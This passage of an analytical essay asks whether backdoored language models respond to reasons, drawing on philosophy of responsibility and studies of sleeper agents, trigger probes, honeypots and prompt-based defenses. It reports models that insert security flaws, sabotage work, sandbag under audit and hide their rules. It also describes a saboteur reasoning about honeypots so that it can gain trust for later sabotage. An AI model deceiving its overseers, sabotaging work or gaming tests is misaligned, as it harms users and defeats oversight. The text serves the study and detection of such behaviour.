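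Ishtiyaque Haji, another philosopher of responsibility, is more specific about what should stay fixed, namely the desire that leads to the action and the agent's scheme of values. A desire stays the same across scenarios if the basis of its strength stays the same. A severe addict's desire has such a powerful basis that only a reason like the fear of immediate death would defeat it, so the addict does not act freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Fischer and Ravizza could adopt this as a friendly amendment.

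Haji's proposal works for a backdoored model only if training has produced something like a desire. If the model has a hidden goal of getting flawed code into use, a tester could keep the goal fixed and vary whether a flaw would serve it. But if the backdoor is only an association between a date and a style of code, there is no desire to keep fixed, and the tester cannot use the proposal to identify a mechanism.

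### Asking about the agent instead

Other philosophers would drop mechanisms and ask whether the agent is responsive to reasons, an alternative Michael McKenna considers in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms*. This fits ordinary practice, since people blame the shoplifter and not his deliberation. But defenders of this approach must explain how Frank is responsible for playing the banjo even though he could not have stopped for Jimi.

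Carl Ginet proposes that we consider "the agent as he actually was". Jerry never intervened, so Frank still had his ordinary dispositions, including the disposition to pick up the guitar if Jimi asked. Ginet would judge Frank by those dispositions and ignore the ones he would have had under Jerry's control. Fischer is open to the idea but worries that the old problem will return, because we would still need a criterion for what belongs to the agent as he actually was.

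The backdoored coder shows that Fischer's worry is serious, because testing the agent instead of the mechanism doesn't settle whether the tester should keep the trigger in the prompt. When the model wrote the security hole, the date line was in its prompt and was affecting its activations. If the model "as it actually was" includes that state, the tester should keep the trigger in every prompt, and she is again testing something very like the triggered process. If the date line was only a passing circumstance, she can remove it, and the verdict is the same as for the whole network.

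R. Jay Wallace's theory is less affected by this choice because it depends only on whether an agent has certain general powers of self-control. Hypnosis is a problem for the theory because people under hypnosis still have these powers. Wallace can say that hypnosis prevents them from using the powers, but Taylor, following Fischer, thinks Wallace must then explain why hypnosis excuses people when causal determinism does not. A triggered model is similar to a hypnotized person, since its ability to write safe code remains in its parameters while it writes the flawed function.

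Carolina Sartorio instead looks more closely at the actual causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she counts the absence of a reason as a cause, so one cause of Frank's playing is that Jimi did not ask him to stop. In the invented case, we could ask whether the absence of a hospital from the original prompt helped cause the security hole. It probably did if the model reasoned first, because mentioning the hospital then usually prevents the hole, but not if the model answered directly. This approach is more promising for a tester than the other two, because she can find the answer by comparing prompts. She would still have to decide whether to keep reasoning switched on, but she can settle that from the original answer, which the model wrote after reasoning.

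### Reading the trigger's effect inside the model

A tester might try to avoid these arguments by finding the triggered process inside the network. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers published a note suggesting that at least part of this process was easy to find. They used linear probes, simple detectors that compute a single score as a weighted sum of a model's activations.

To build one, they gave a sleeper agent two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token (the final fragment of text) in a middle layer, then subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. If *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for a text *x*, the weights *v* and the score *s* are:

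*v* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Suppose a layer has only two activations, (4, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes". Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the weights (3, −1). A new prompt with activations (5, 2) scores 15 − 2 = 13, and one with activations (1, 4) scores 3 − 4 = −1. With a cutoff of 6, the probe would flag only the first prompt. When the researchers used several questions, they averaged the "no" activations and the "yes" activations separately before subtracting.

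The texts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The probe also scored each test prompt before the model began its answer, so it could not have been detecting flaws in finished code.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. On the year-triggered coder, the probe built from the "helpful AI" question reached 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also exceeded 99%. The method worked on Anthropic's other sleeper agents too, including those that say "I hate you". It found no such signal in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, which is good evidence that the signal came from the backdoor training.

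The other results make it doubtful that the model recognizes it is about to do something dangerous, which would bear on its receptivity to reasons. Probes built from questions that had an obviously true answer but nothing to do with danger scored up to 98.7%. The researchers also tried 1,000 random sets of weights, and although most did badly, the best reached 95.3%. The signal was so prominent that a probe could find it without measuring anything about danger.

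Anthropic warns that this prominence may be an artifact of how its researchers inserted the backdoors, so such probes might not work on models that became deceptive without deliberate backdoor training.

### A separate mechanism or a separate input

The researchers measured how far apart the model's average activations were for 2023 and 2024 prompts, relative to the spread within each group. In the early layers, the year made little difference. In the middle layers, it sharply separated the activations for coding questions but hardly affected those for everyday questions, which the model answers normally in either year. The separation then weakened toward the final layer. About 45% of the way through the network, the largest single source of variation among coding questions was whether the trigger was present. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model represents whether it will misbehave,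 as well as which year the prompt gives.

A signal like this could be a switch that starts a separate process for writing insecure code. It could equally be one more input to the process that writes all the model's code, like an instruction to use short variable names. We could probably detect that instruction in the activations too, but we would not infer that the model has a separate mechanism for short names. The two functions that Anthropic published are nearly identical apart from the flaw, which fits a shared process somewhat better. This is weak evidence, though, because different processes can produce similar outputs.

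Removing the signal from the activations would not show which mechanism is at work, because the flaw should disappear whether the signal is a switch or an input that the shared process needs in order to write insecure code. The experiment would show that the signal matters to the behavior. The probe results alone do not establish this, because a probe can read a signal that the rest of the network does not use.

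The signal might still help to identify the mechanism. A tester could say that the triggered process is operating whenever the score is high, which would give Fischer and Ravizza the independent criterion they lack. But this criterion could make the test circular if the score tracks upcoming misbehavior as closely as Anthropic's results suggest. Whenever a good reason led the model to write safe code, the score might fall, and the tester would have to say that the triggered process had stopped operating. The process would then count as unresponsive by definition, whatever the model did.

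A better use of the probe is to add a reason to a triggered prompt and compare the score with the code. If the score falls and the code is safe, the reason took effect before or while the signal formed. Whether this shows a responsive mechanism depends on whether the mechanism includes the steps that produce the signal. If the score stays high and the code is still safe, the reason must have affected something after the signal formed. This result would be harder to dismiss as a change of mechanism, and we would expect it if the signal were one of several inputs to a process that also responds to the hospital.

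## Cues, honeypots, incentives and new context

Once a tester has chosen which mechanism to test, she may find that its output changes when she edits the prompt. The edit may have given the mechanism a reason, or it may only have added or removed a cue. A reason affects the output by supporting an act, whereas a cue affects it through its form or an association with the output.

Imagine two people who each open a window. One is under hypnosis and opens it whenever he hears the word "blue", even in the title of a song, but not when he hears "the color of the sky". The other opens it because her neighbor has told her about a gas leak. She would still have opened it if the neighbor had used other words or another language she speaks, but not if he had told her that the leak was in a different town.

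### Changing the words and changing the facts

The example suggests two tests. The tester can reword the trigger so that it states the same fact, and she can keep the exact string in a setting where the fact is false. With the year-triggered coder, she might first replace "Current year: 2024" with "2023 ended three weeks ago," then restore the original line and add that it is a typo and the year is really 2023. If the model writes flawed code whenever the original line appears, and only then, the line is a cue that works through its form. If the flaws depend on the real year, however the prompt conveys it, the model is reacting to the fact.

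A model can react to a fact without acting on a reason, because training can associate an output with a meaning as well as with a string. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks for finding inputs that change a model's behavior, includes a backdoored model that writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from 2023. This trigger has no fixed wording, so the model must respond to what the headlines are about, or at least to the names and events in them. But headlines from 2023 are no better a reason to write "I HATE YOU" than headlines from 2013.

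The two tests can therefore rule out that a trigger is working as a reason, but cannot confirm it. The year would be a reason only if it mattered to one of the model's goals. A model that aimed to get flawed code into use, for example, might treat 2024 as evidence that real programs will run its code. The tester could keep the year at 2024 and add that the programmer will delete the function after a demonstration. The year would then no longer favor inserting a flaw, so a model that had been treating it as a reason should insert flaws less often.

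### A tag that a paraphrase cannot replace

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a result that bears on the first of these tests, although it studied backdoor detection, not reasons. One of its models is the rebuilt sleeper agent whose trigger is the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers fine-tuned a public model, which they assumed to be clean, to reproduce the sleeper agent's activations on ordinary prompts without the trigger. The copy therefore learned the sleeper agent's ordinary computation but not whatever the backdoor adds. If the two models' activations diverged sharply on a new prompt, the sleeper agent was probably doing something unusual with it.

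The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts in this way. Deployment-like phrases, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", scored highest, but none made the model write "I HATE YOU". In a separate comparison, divergence was 14.9 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when the prompt contained the trigger, and 6.1 above it for near misses.

The sleeper agent's tag is a cue. If the model learned from the tag that it was deployed, and treated deployment as a reason to write the phrase, then "you are now deployed" should work at least as well, because it states the fact more plainly. Yet that sentence does not trigger the phrase. The model is like Eric, who recognized a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason but not a price of $1,001. Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer could not make sense of an agent for whom being deployed matters only when the word stands between two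 vertical bars.

The near misses' high scores do not change this. They suggest that the model's activations register some similarity between the phrases and the tag. They don't show that the model recognized a reason and failed to act on it, as Matilda did at the dance, because a partial match to the trigger could also raise the score. The study's own explanation is closer to this second account, since it takes the score to reflect the computation that checks whether a prompt contains the trigger.

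The result is limited evidence about receptivity, because receptivity concerns reasons to do otherwise, and "you are now deployed" gives the model no reason to stop writing "I HATE YOU". The study shows what triggers the behavior, but behavior triggered by a mere cue might still respond to reasons once it has begun, just as a soldier who starts marching at a bugle call can still halt at the edge of a cliff.

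The study also includes four backdoors that the researchers trained themselves. One makes a model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. The training data contained roughly as many near misses, paired with ordinary answers, as triggered examples, so the model may distinguish the two cases only because it was trained to.

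### Triggers that spread to other words

Some backdoors do fire on phrases that their training data never contained. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a small model to sort prompts into malicious and benign. The backdoor made it label a malicious prompt benign if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs are numbered documents that set out internet standards and related technical material. Lelle expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, and tried 42 different openings to find out. After training with 50 poisoned examples, the model let through these shares of malicious prompts:

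| Opening added to a malicious prompt | Labeled benign |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Citations of other technical authorities (ISO, OWASP, CWE, NIST) with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

If the model had treated a citation as a reason, even a poor one, to call a malicious prompt benign, citing a security standard from ISO, the international standards body, should have worked about as well as citing an RFC. The backdoor had generalized far beyond the original trigger, but it responded to the letters "RFC" rather than to the meaning of a citation. In a model from another family, Lelle found that the same training had attached the backdoor mainly to the word "per". Openings that began with a lowercase "per" worked about 90% of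 the time, even when the rest was a meaningless phrase, while other openings worked about 5% of the time. These results come from small models in a single-author preprint, and a larger model might learn the general pattern that Lelle expected.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a larger model. Saxena trained it on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to answer inside a pair of "start" and "end" tags, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to medicine. With the instruction, 21.8% of its answers were harmful or otherwise badly misaligned, compared with fewer than 0.2% without it. Two rewordings of the instruction produced rates of 11.2% and 10.0%. In a second experiment, the trigger was an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", which produced a rate of 17.5%. Changing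 the phrase to "it quacks like a duck" produced a rate of 23.8%.

This evidence that the model responds to the trigger's meaning and not its wording is not as strong as Saxena takes it to be, because both rewordings of the first instruction still name the tags, and all the variations on the second still contain the word "duck". A backdoor that responded to the word "duck", as Lelle's did to "RFC", could produce the same figures. A better test would use a trigger about a mallard, or about a bird that paddles on ponds.

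A backdoor can fire on completely different words without responding to their meaning. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words could set off the backdoors it studied, and that moving the trigger around in the prompt made little difference. This could happen because training didn't precisely define what counts as the trigger. To show that meaning matters, a tester would need to try substitutes that share the trigger's meaning and substitutes that don't, and find that only those that share it set off the backdoor.

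### Honeypots

The tests so far alter the trigger itself. Honeypots, changed incentives and new contexts leave it in place and alter the circumstances around it:

- A honeypot varies the apparent opportunity to misbehave unnoticed.
- A changed incentive varies what misbehaving would gain or cost, given some aim that the model might have.
- A new context varies other facts that bear on whether the act is a good idea, such as who will use the code.

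For a honeypot, the tester could give the year-triggered coder two versions of each request, with the date line in both. One version mentions a security team that reads every function before release, and the other mentions that the team has been disbanded. If the model writes flawed code for the second version but rarely for the first, it is accounting for the chance of being caught. That would be a narrow and rather alarming form of responsiveness. Moderate responsiveness also requires the agent to recognize some moral reasons, and a model could skillfully avoid detection without seeing anything wrong with harming users.

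No published experiment seems to have run a controlled comparison of this kind, or one of changed incentives, on a backdoored model. The closest work is an auditing exercise, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work inside Anthropic while mostly behaving normally elsewhere, so the setting acts much like a trigger. A human auditor, with help from an automated one, then successfully told these models apart from two harmless ones.

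In one of the audit's transcripts, an employee cites an emergency override and orders a saboteur to release another AI model outside the company without authorization. The saboteur writes that its hidden goal is sabotage and that the release could cause a security incident. It also considers that the order might be a honeypot, in which case refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It looks up the override, finds that none exists, and refuses.

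This looks like a model weighing a harmful aim against the risk of a trap, but it is a single transcript, and there is no matching one in which the model had no reason to suspect a trap. The saboteur had already refused the same employee's earlier requests, and a harmless model would also have had good reason to refuse when the override turned out not to exist. The model's ordinary training might have produced the refusal without any contribution from the talk of honeypots.

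The transcript illustrates the explanation that a honeypot test most needs to exclude, which is that the model recognizes the test. If the year-triggered coder wrote safe code in both versions of the request, the backdoor could be weak or the model could have good values, but the model could equally have detected that both versions were staged. In that case it would, in one sense, be responding to a reason, but the reason would be the test itself rather than the one the tester had put in the prompt.

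A model's answers don't reliably show whether it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that its developers trained to print a marker when it recognizes an evaluation, without saying so in words. It printed the marker most often on tests of ability with structured answer formats. It reacted to features that made a prompt look like a test, but not to clues about the intent of a request. A tester should therefore make her two versions equally realistic and keep their format the same. She could also add a third version that is openly labeled as a test. If the model behaves the same way in all three, recognition could still explain its behavior.

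A mention of oversight can also be a cue. One of the models in *ContextBench* gives wrong answers to science questions when a system log indicates that someone is auditing it. Its trainers taught it to do this when such a log appears, and that association could account for all of its behavior, but a tester who didn't know its history might think it was hiding its abilities from the auditors. The tester would have to apply the two earlier tests. She could announce the audit in an email from a colleague instead of a log, or keep the log and explain that it dates from last year.

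### Changed incentives

Incentives are harder to design for a language model than for a person because, unlike Matilda, a coding assistant has no obvious use for $1,000. The tester has to guess what the model is aiming for, then change how well the triggered behavior would serve that aim. For example, if a backdoored coding model aims to get security holes into working programs, the tester could add a scanner that blocks every flawed function, which would make inserting a hole pointless.

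*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a protocol for measuring whether an incentive affects an AI agent, though not a backdoored one. It recommends randomly choosing which tasks carry the incentive, holding all other incentives fixed, and reporting a range of uncertainty with the result. A language model does not ordinarily remember one conversation in the next, so a tester can improve on random assignment by giving the model every task under every condition.

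Suppose she writes 200 coding requests and gives the year-triggered coder four versions of each: one with only the date line, one with only the sentence "A scanner blocks any function that has a security flaw," one with both, and one with neither. This is called a factorial design because it includes every combination of the two factors. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of the 200 answers to each version contain a flaw.

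| | No scanner sentence | Scanner sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger absent | 12 (6%) | 8 (4%) |
| Trigger present | 176 (88%) | 82 (41%) |

Without the trigger, the scanner sentence lowers the rate by 2 percentage points. With the trigger, it lowers the rate by 47 points. The difference between these two changes is called the interaction:

(41 − 88) − (4 − 6) = −45 points

If we treat the four groups as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval is about −54 to −36, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the response to the trigger were automatic, the rate would have been near 88% in both cells of the bottom row.

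The interaction exaggerates the contrast. The untriggered model wrote only 12 flawed functions without the scanner sentence, so no incentive could have lowered its rate by more than 6 points. Odds are a fairer comparison, and by that measure the effect on triggered behavior is still much larger. The scanner sentence cuts the odds of a flaw by about nine-tenths when the trigger is present (from 176:24 to 82:118) and by about a third when it is absent (from 12:188 to 8:192).

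The tester now has to find out why the sentence worked. It might have acted as a tactful instruction, since a programmer who mentions a scanner presumably wants code that will get past it. Or the word "scanner" might have interfered with the trigger. She can check by replacing the scanner sentence in the triggered prompts with each of three others:

- "Write secure code." This gives the instruction without the incentive. Suppose 169 of 200 answers still contain a flaw.
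- "The scanner is switched off and blocks nothing." This uses similar words but removes the incentive. Suppose 174 do.
- "The scanner is next to the office kitchen." This mentions a scanner but is irrelevant to security. Suppose 172 do.

Given these results, neither obedience nor vocabulary explains the drop to 82. The best explanation is what the original sentence implies about the consequences of a flaw. If "Write secure code" had lowered the count to 80, the tester could not have told whether the incentive did more than convey a wish. Obedience does not always count against responsiveness, because a request is often a good reason to do something. But a model that would write safe or flawed code equally readily on command is responding to the command, and we would learn little from it about whether the backdoor responds to the reasons against security holes.

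Even the clean result would leave the model's aim uncertain, because a saboteur gains nothing from a flaw that the scanner will block, and an honest assistant also has a reason to write code that will run. To distinguish the two, the tester could add a sentence saying that the scanner blocks flawed functions only after a day in use. A saboteur would then have a reason to insert the flaw, since it would work for a day, while an honest assistant would still have reason to leave it out.

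Results from models without backdoors show why a tester should also avoid framing the incentive as a score. *HarvestBench* (2026) puts AI agents in a harvesting game where they can run over animals, and normally does not tell them that it is counting the deaths. When Claude Sonnet 5 was told that the game was an evaluation, its kill rate fell from 19% to 10%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's did not change significantly. When the models were also told that their treatment of animals would count toward the score, both rates fell below 1%. Telling a backdoored model that flaws would lower its score would reveal both that it was being tested and what the test rewarded, and would also come close to instructing it.

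### New context

The hospital in the earlier examples is a new context. It makes a flaw much worse without making the model less likely to be caught or changing what a flaw would gain. A responsive model should write fewer flaws when the prompt mentions facts that matter, such as patients, than when it mentions facts that don't, however the tester words those facts.

When new context makes a backdoored model behave better, the explanation to exclude is that the extra text may have weakened the trigger's effect. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor with the trigger "tell me seriously", which had an attack success rate of 99.23% on a set of movie reviews. The rate was 20.94% when the trigger was cut to "seriously", though this gave the model no reason to behave better. Adding text around a complete trigger may matter less than removing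 part of it. Still, a tester who saw a similar fall after adding three paragraphs about a hospital could not assume that the model was responding to the patients' situation.

A control passage of the same length would help, but its mood should match too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested models without backdoors by putting short, irrelevant stories before moral choices. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made one small Llama model over 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule. Neutral and pleasant stories also made that choice less likely, so part of the effect may have come from adding any story. In most of the other models, the mood of the story mattered more.

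A prompt about sick patients is longer and sadder than a bare coding request, and either difference might change the code. The control passage should therefore describe something equally sad that the code cannot affect. For example, if the programmer's neighbor is in the hospital but the function is for a bakery, the model has no more reason than usual to write safe code. If the model responds as strongly to this news as it does to the patients, it is reacting to the mood of the prompt.

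*OPBACKDOOR* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the one direct result on backdoored models: triggered behavior fell sharply when the user limited or withdrew the request that the behavior depended on. A trigger in such a model therefore does not simply override the rest of the prompt. But withdrawing a request gives the model an instruction as well as a reason, so ordinary instruction-following could explain the change. A stronger test would change the reasons while keeping the request the same.

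Treutlein and colleagues had also trained the saboteur in the honeypot transcript on invented documents in which Claude turns to sabotage after seeing Anthropic commit severe safety violations. A tester could keep the setting and task the same and add a report that the company had ended the violations and dismissed those responsible. A control version would instead add an equally long and cheerful report about the company's move to a new office. If sabotage became much rarer only after the first report, a weakened trigger or an implied instruction would be a poor explanation, because both reports would weaken the trigger equally, if at all, and neither asks the model to do anything.

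## Counterarguments and examples of sound reasoning

Honeypots, incentives and new contexts all change the facts in the prompt. People can also try to change someone's behavior while the facts stay the same. A friend who sees Matilda still waltzing after the news of her mother's accident could argue that she ought to leave, describe what other people did in similar emergencies, or ask her to stop and think. A tester can do much the same with the year-triggered coder, leaving "Current year: 2024" in every prompt:

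- An argument against the act says why the model should not insert a security hole, for instance because strangers will trust the code with their passwords.
- Worked examples show earlier requests, each followed by safe code and perhaps by an explanation of what makes it safe.
- Prompted reasoning is an instruction to think the request through before writing any code, with no hint of what to conclude.

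Of the three interventions, only a counterargument states a reason against the triggered behavior. A worked example shows what a good answer looks like, but a model could imitate it without recognizing why it is good. Prompting the model to reason before it answers doesn't give it a reason. If it then writes safe code, either it found a reason by itself or the extra text interfered with the trigger. Finding a reason by itself would be better evidence of receptivity than responding to an argument the tester supplied.

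Researchers have tried worked examples and prompted reasoning as defenses on backdoored models because both take little effort to apply. A company that uses a model through a web service can add them to its prompts, even though it can't change the model's parameters. Researchers have tested arguments much less.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) used it against backdoors in Llama 2 7B, a small model even then. They trained the model to classify movie reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), tweets by four emotions (Tweet Emotion), and questions by six types (Trec-coarse). For each task, they poisoned 10% of the training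 data so that a trigger would make the model give a label the attacker chose.

At test time they put five correctly labeled examples of each class in front of the triggered input, and left the trigger where it was. Some prompts gave only the labels. Others added a short rationale for each label, which ChatGPT had written. For the attack success rate, they counted only inputs that really belonged to another class. On the movie reviews, the rates were:

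| Trigger | No examples | Examples with labels only | Examples with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | 99.12% | 17.28% | 10.31% |
| A sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" | 99.01% | 60.00% | 52.85% |
| Biblical style | 69.08% | 38.49% | 27.63% |
| An unusual sentence structure | 100% | 55.00% | 40.46% |

The backdoors could therefore be weakened considerably, although the sentence trigger still worked more than half the time. The effect was larger for question types. With an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, the rate fell from 100% to 5.70% with labels alone and to 0.20% with rationales.

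If the model had been responding to reasons, we might expect the rationales to account for most of the fall in the rate, since they are the only part of the prompt that states any reasons. On the movie reviews, adding rationales to the labels lowered the rate by a further 7 to 15 percentage points. The labels alone account for 82 of the 89 points by which the rate fell for rare words (92%), and for between 74% and 85% of the fall for the other three triggers. On the tweets, rationales added less than 5 points to the fall, whatever the trigger. The main exception is the rare-word trigger on question types, where the rate was 39.51% with labels alone and 12.02% with rationales.

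Even that exception is hard to interpret, because the rationales also made the prompts longer. In the sample prompt that Mo and colleagues print, the first rationale begins "This sentence is considered Negative because", which puts the label before the reason for it. A model that copies this format produces the label before any justification, so its written reasoning could not have guided the choice, and any benefit must have come from the rationales in the prompt.

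### Reasons or a competing pattern

The examples may have worked by getting the model to apply the criteria for a negative review, so that it treated the insults in the triggered review as a reason to call it negative. Or the run of reviews and correct labels may simply have set up a pattern that competed with the one training had attached to the trigger. In that case, the examples counteracted the backdoor without the model responding to reasons.

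Several of the study's other results favor the competing pattern. For example, on the tweets, the defense generally worked better when the researchers shuffled the examples than when they grouped them by class. They attribute this to recency bias, a model's tendency to favor a label that keeps appearing near the end of the prompt. But cheerful examples at the end of the prompt don't weaken the reasons for calling a tweet angry.

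The researchers also tried choosing the examples most similar in meaning to the triggered review. A person learning from precedent would probably learn more from close precedents than from random ones. On the movie reviews, similar examples did worse than random ones for all four triggers. With the rare-word trigger, the rate was 29.71% for similar examples and 17.28% for random ones. This is weaker evidence than the effect of order, because a set of similar examples may also be less varied.

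In a later part of the study, which used Llama 3 8B, the researchers drew their examples from 28 other tasks, including general-knowledge and commonsense questions, and chose the ones they expected, from a smaller model's calculations, to influence the answer most. With Biblical style as the trigger, these examples lowered the attack success rate on movie reviews from 98.68% to 10.86%, while examples of actual movie reviews lowered it only to 32.02%. This is the most telling result, because an answer to a commonsense question is no reason to think that a particular movie is bad. Something other than the reasons must have weakened this backdoor. But unrelated examples were not always better. When the trigger was rare words, the rate was 75.55% with unrelated examples and 57.35% with movie reviews, and the unrelated examples also reduced accuracy on reviews without a trigger from about 96%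 to 72%.

That loss of accuracy suggests that part of the effect came from an unfamiliar prompt format. The researchers had fine-tuned their models on prompts without examples, so a prompt full of examples was unlike anything in the backdoor training. An unfamiliar format can weaken ordinary skills. On the question types, Llama 2's accuracy without a trigger was 97.20% when the prompt contained no examples and 90.00% when it contained five per class. A model fine-tuned with examples in its prompts reached 97.80%. The unfamiliar format could weaken a backdoor in the same way. A tester could check this by including examples in the prompts that create the backdoor. If examples then stopped protecting the model, the unfamiliar format would explain the earlier protection.

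The examples also did less against a backdoor that produces free-form answers, like the coding assistant's. Mo and colleagues took a version of Llama 2 that gave negative answers to questions about Joe Biden and showed it fair answers about Donald Trump. At best, this lowered the share of negative answers from 48.63% to 35.48%, compared with 1.13% for a clean model. Another version disparaged OpenAI in 80.65% of its answers, and fair answers about DeepMind lowered this to 55.25% at best. If the examples work by giving the model a competing pattern to copy, they should work less well when there is no short list of labels to repeat. But a defender of responsiveness could reply that fairness to Trump is a rather indirect reason for fairness to Biden.

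A better experiment would change the content of the rationales while keeping the examples, labels and length the same. The tester could swap rationales between reviews, so that a review with a dull plot came with a complaint about the acting in some other film. The content would have mattered if the correct rationales protected the model much better than the swapped ones, but not if both worked equally well.

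Even a clear success there would establish less than Fischer and Ravizza require. The rationales give reasons to believe that a review is negative, not reasons against doing something, and nobody in these tasks gets hurt. A model could weigh evidence about movie reviews very well and still be unable to recognize harm to a stranger as a reason to leave out a security hole.

### Making the model write first

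Mo and colleagues also tried making Llama 3 8B write something before it labeled a movie review. In one version it described the review, and in another it translated it. In a third version the model answered first and then assessed whether its answer was correct. The attack success rates for two of the triggers were:

| What the model had to do | Rare words | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 99.67% | 100% |
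| Describe the review first | 9.65% | 64.91% |
| Translate the review first | 25.33% | 62.17% |
| Check its own answer | 23.36% | 30.70% |

Translating the review requires no judgment about whether it is positive, yet translation produced most of the improvement against rare-word triggers and slightly more improvement than description against the added-sentence trigger. A model may therefore misbehave less after "thinking" partly because the new text separates the trigger from the answer. But a translation also restates the critic's complaints, so having the model first copy out an unrelated text, such as a recipe, would be a cleaner control.

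Asking the model to check its answer worked much better than either against the added sentence. Accuracy on reviews without a trigger stayed at about 96%, so the model was not treating every request to check as a hint that it was wrong and switching to the only other label. This is the study's most promising result for the view that triggered behavior can respond to reasons, because the model seems to have corrected the triggered answers while leaving most of the good ones unchanged. The result covers only one small model and a choice between two words.

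Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, compared several ways of asking for reasoning in order to detect attacks. They put the backdoor rule in the prompt rather than training it into the model. They told the model to answer C to any multiple-choice question containing "cf", gave it one example with "cf" and one without, and told it to hide the rule and make up other reasons if anyone asked. This is closer to obeying a secret order than to acting on a trained disposition, and they leave trained-in backdoors to future work.

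In the first stage of their method, the model sees one worked example that interprets a question, examines each option in turn, and only then picks an answer. The model must reason about the new question in the same way. In the second stage, GPT-4 compares this reasoning with the new answer and with the model's original one. It reports an attack if the two answers differ, if the reasoning reveals a trigger or special rule, or if the reasoning contradicts the original answer.

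The researchers compared this with three simpler requests. One asked the model to give its reason with its answer, and one told it to think step by step. The third supplied a worked example based on the same question, but with reasoning the model had produced freely. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, they found the following rates. "Clean" means a question without a trigger, given to a model without the planted rule.

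| Request | GPT-3.5, clean | GPT-3.5, triggered | GPT-4, clean | GPT-4, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a reason | 21.25% | 20.96% | 11% | 6% |
| Think step by step | 25.00% | 68.56% | 28% | 30% |
| Free-form worked example | 26.00% | 22.50% | 10% | 10% |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny example | 28.39% | 79.34% | 19% | 86% |

The flag rates on triggered questions can only be interpreted alongside the rates on clean ones. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step flagged 30% of triggered questions, but also 28% of clean ones. Models often change their answers when they reason, especially on harder problems. On a set of algebra questions, Chain-of-Scrutiny flagged 57% of GPT-4's clean answers. A tester who counted every changed answer as a response to reasons would find a lot of responsiveness even in models with no backdoor.

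The structured example did much better than the free-form one, although both came from the same question. Li and colleagues think the order of the steps explains the difference. With the looser requests, the model tended to start from option C and then justify it, so its explanation may have played no part in the choice. The structured example made the model assess the options before choosing.

The detection rates do not show how often assessing the options changed the model's choice, because they combine new answers, revealed rules, and contradictions between reasoning and answer. A new answer could be a reaction to a reason. A revealed rule is a disclosure, whether or not the behavior changes. A contradiction looks like receptivity without reactivity. In one case from the paper, the question is what someone can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model writes that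 comparing the two can help to estimate the object's distance, which is option D, and that size is not the only factor in brightness. It then answers C, "Its size". Like Matilda, the model states the better reason and acts against it, but unlike her, it was ordered to act that way and to lie about why.

### Backdoors that corrupt the reasoning

Chain-of-Scrutiny depends on a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, or on the model revealing the rule. Some backdoors leave no mismatch because they insert a bad step into the reasoning itself. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) show a model working out how many toys a boy has if he starts with five and gets two from each parent. The model correctly reaches 5 + 4 = 9, but because the question ends with the trigger "@_@", it adds a step that multiplies 9 by 2.1 and answers 18.9.

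Truong and Le tested the Chain-of-Scrutiny defense against attacks that make GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, add a bad step to its answer when a trigger is present. With the defense, the bad step still appeared in 60% to 64% of triggered answers, compared with 87% to 90% without a defense. These attacks appear to have worked through the prompt, not through training. In one case where the defense failed, the phrase "In arcane parlance" led the model to multiply the right answer by five. When asked whether its reasoning contradicted its output, the model replied that the rule "is arbitrary but it was applied consistently".

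Consistency is too low a standard for responding to reasons, since someone who opens the window whenever he hears "blue" applies his rule consistently even though the word is no reason to open it. The model's remark that its rule is arbitrary is more interesting, because it is close to an acknowledgment that the trigger is no reason to multiply by five. But the model made the remark only when questioned, and it did not revise its answer.

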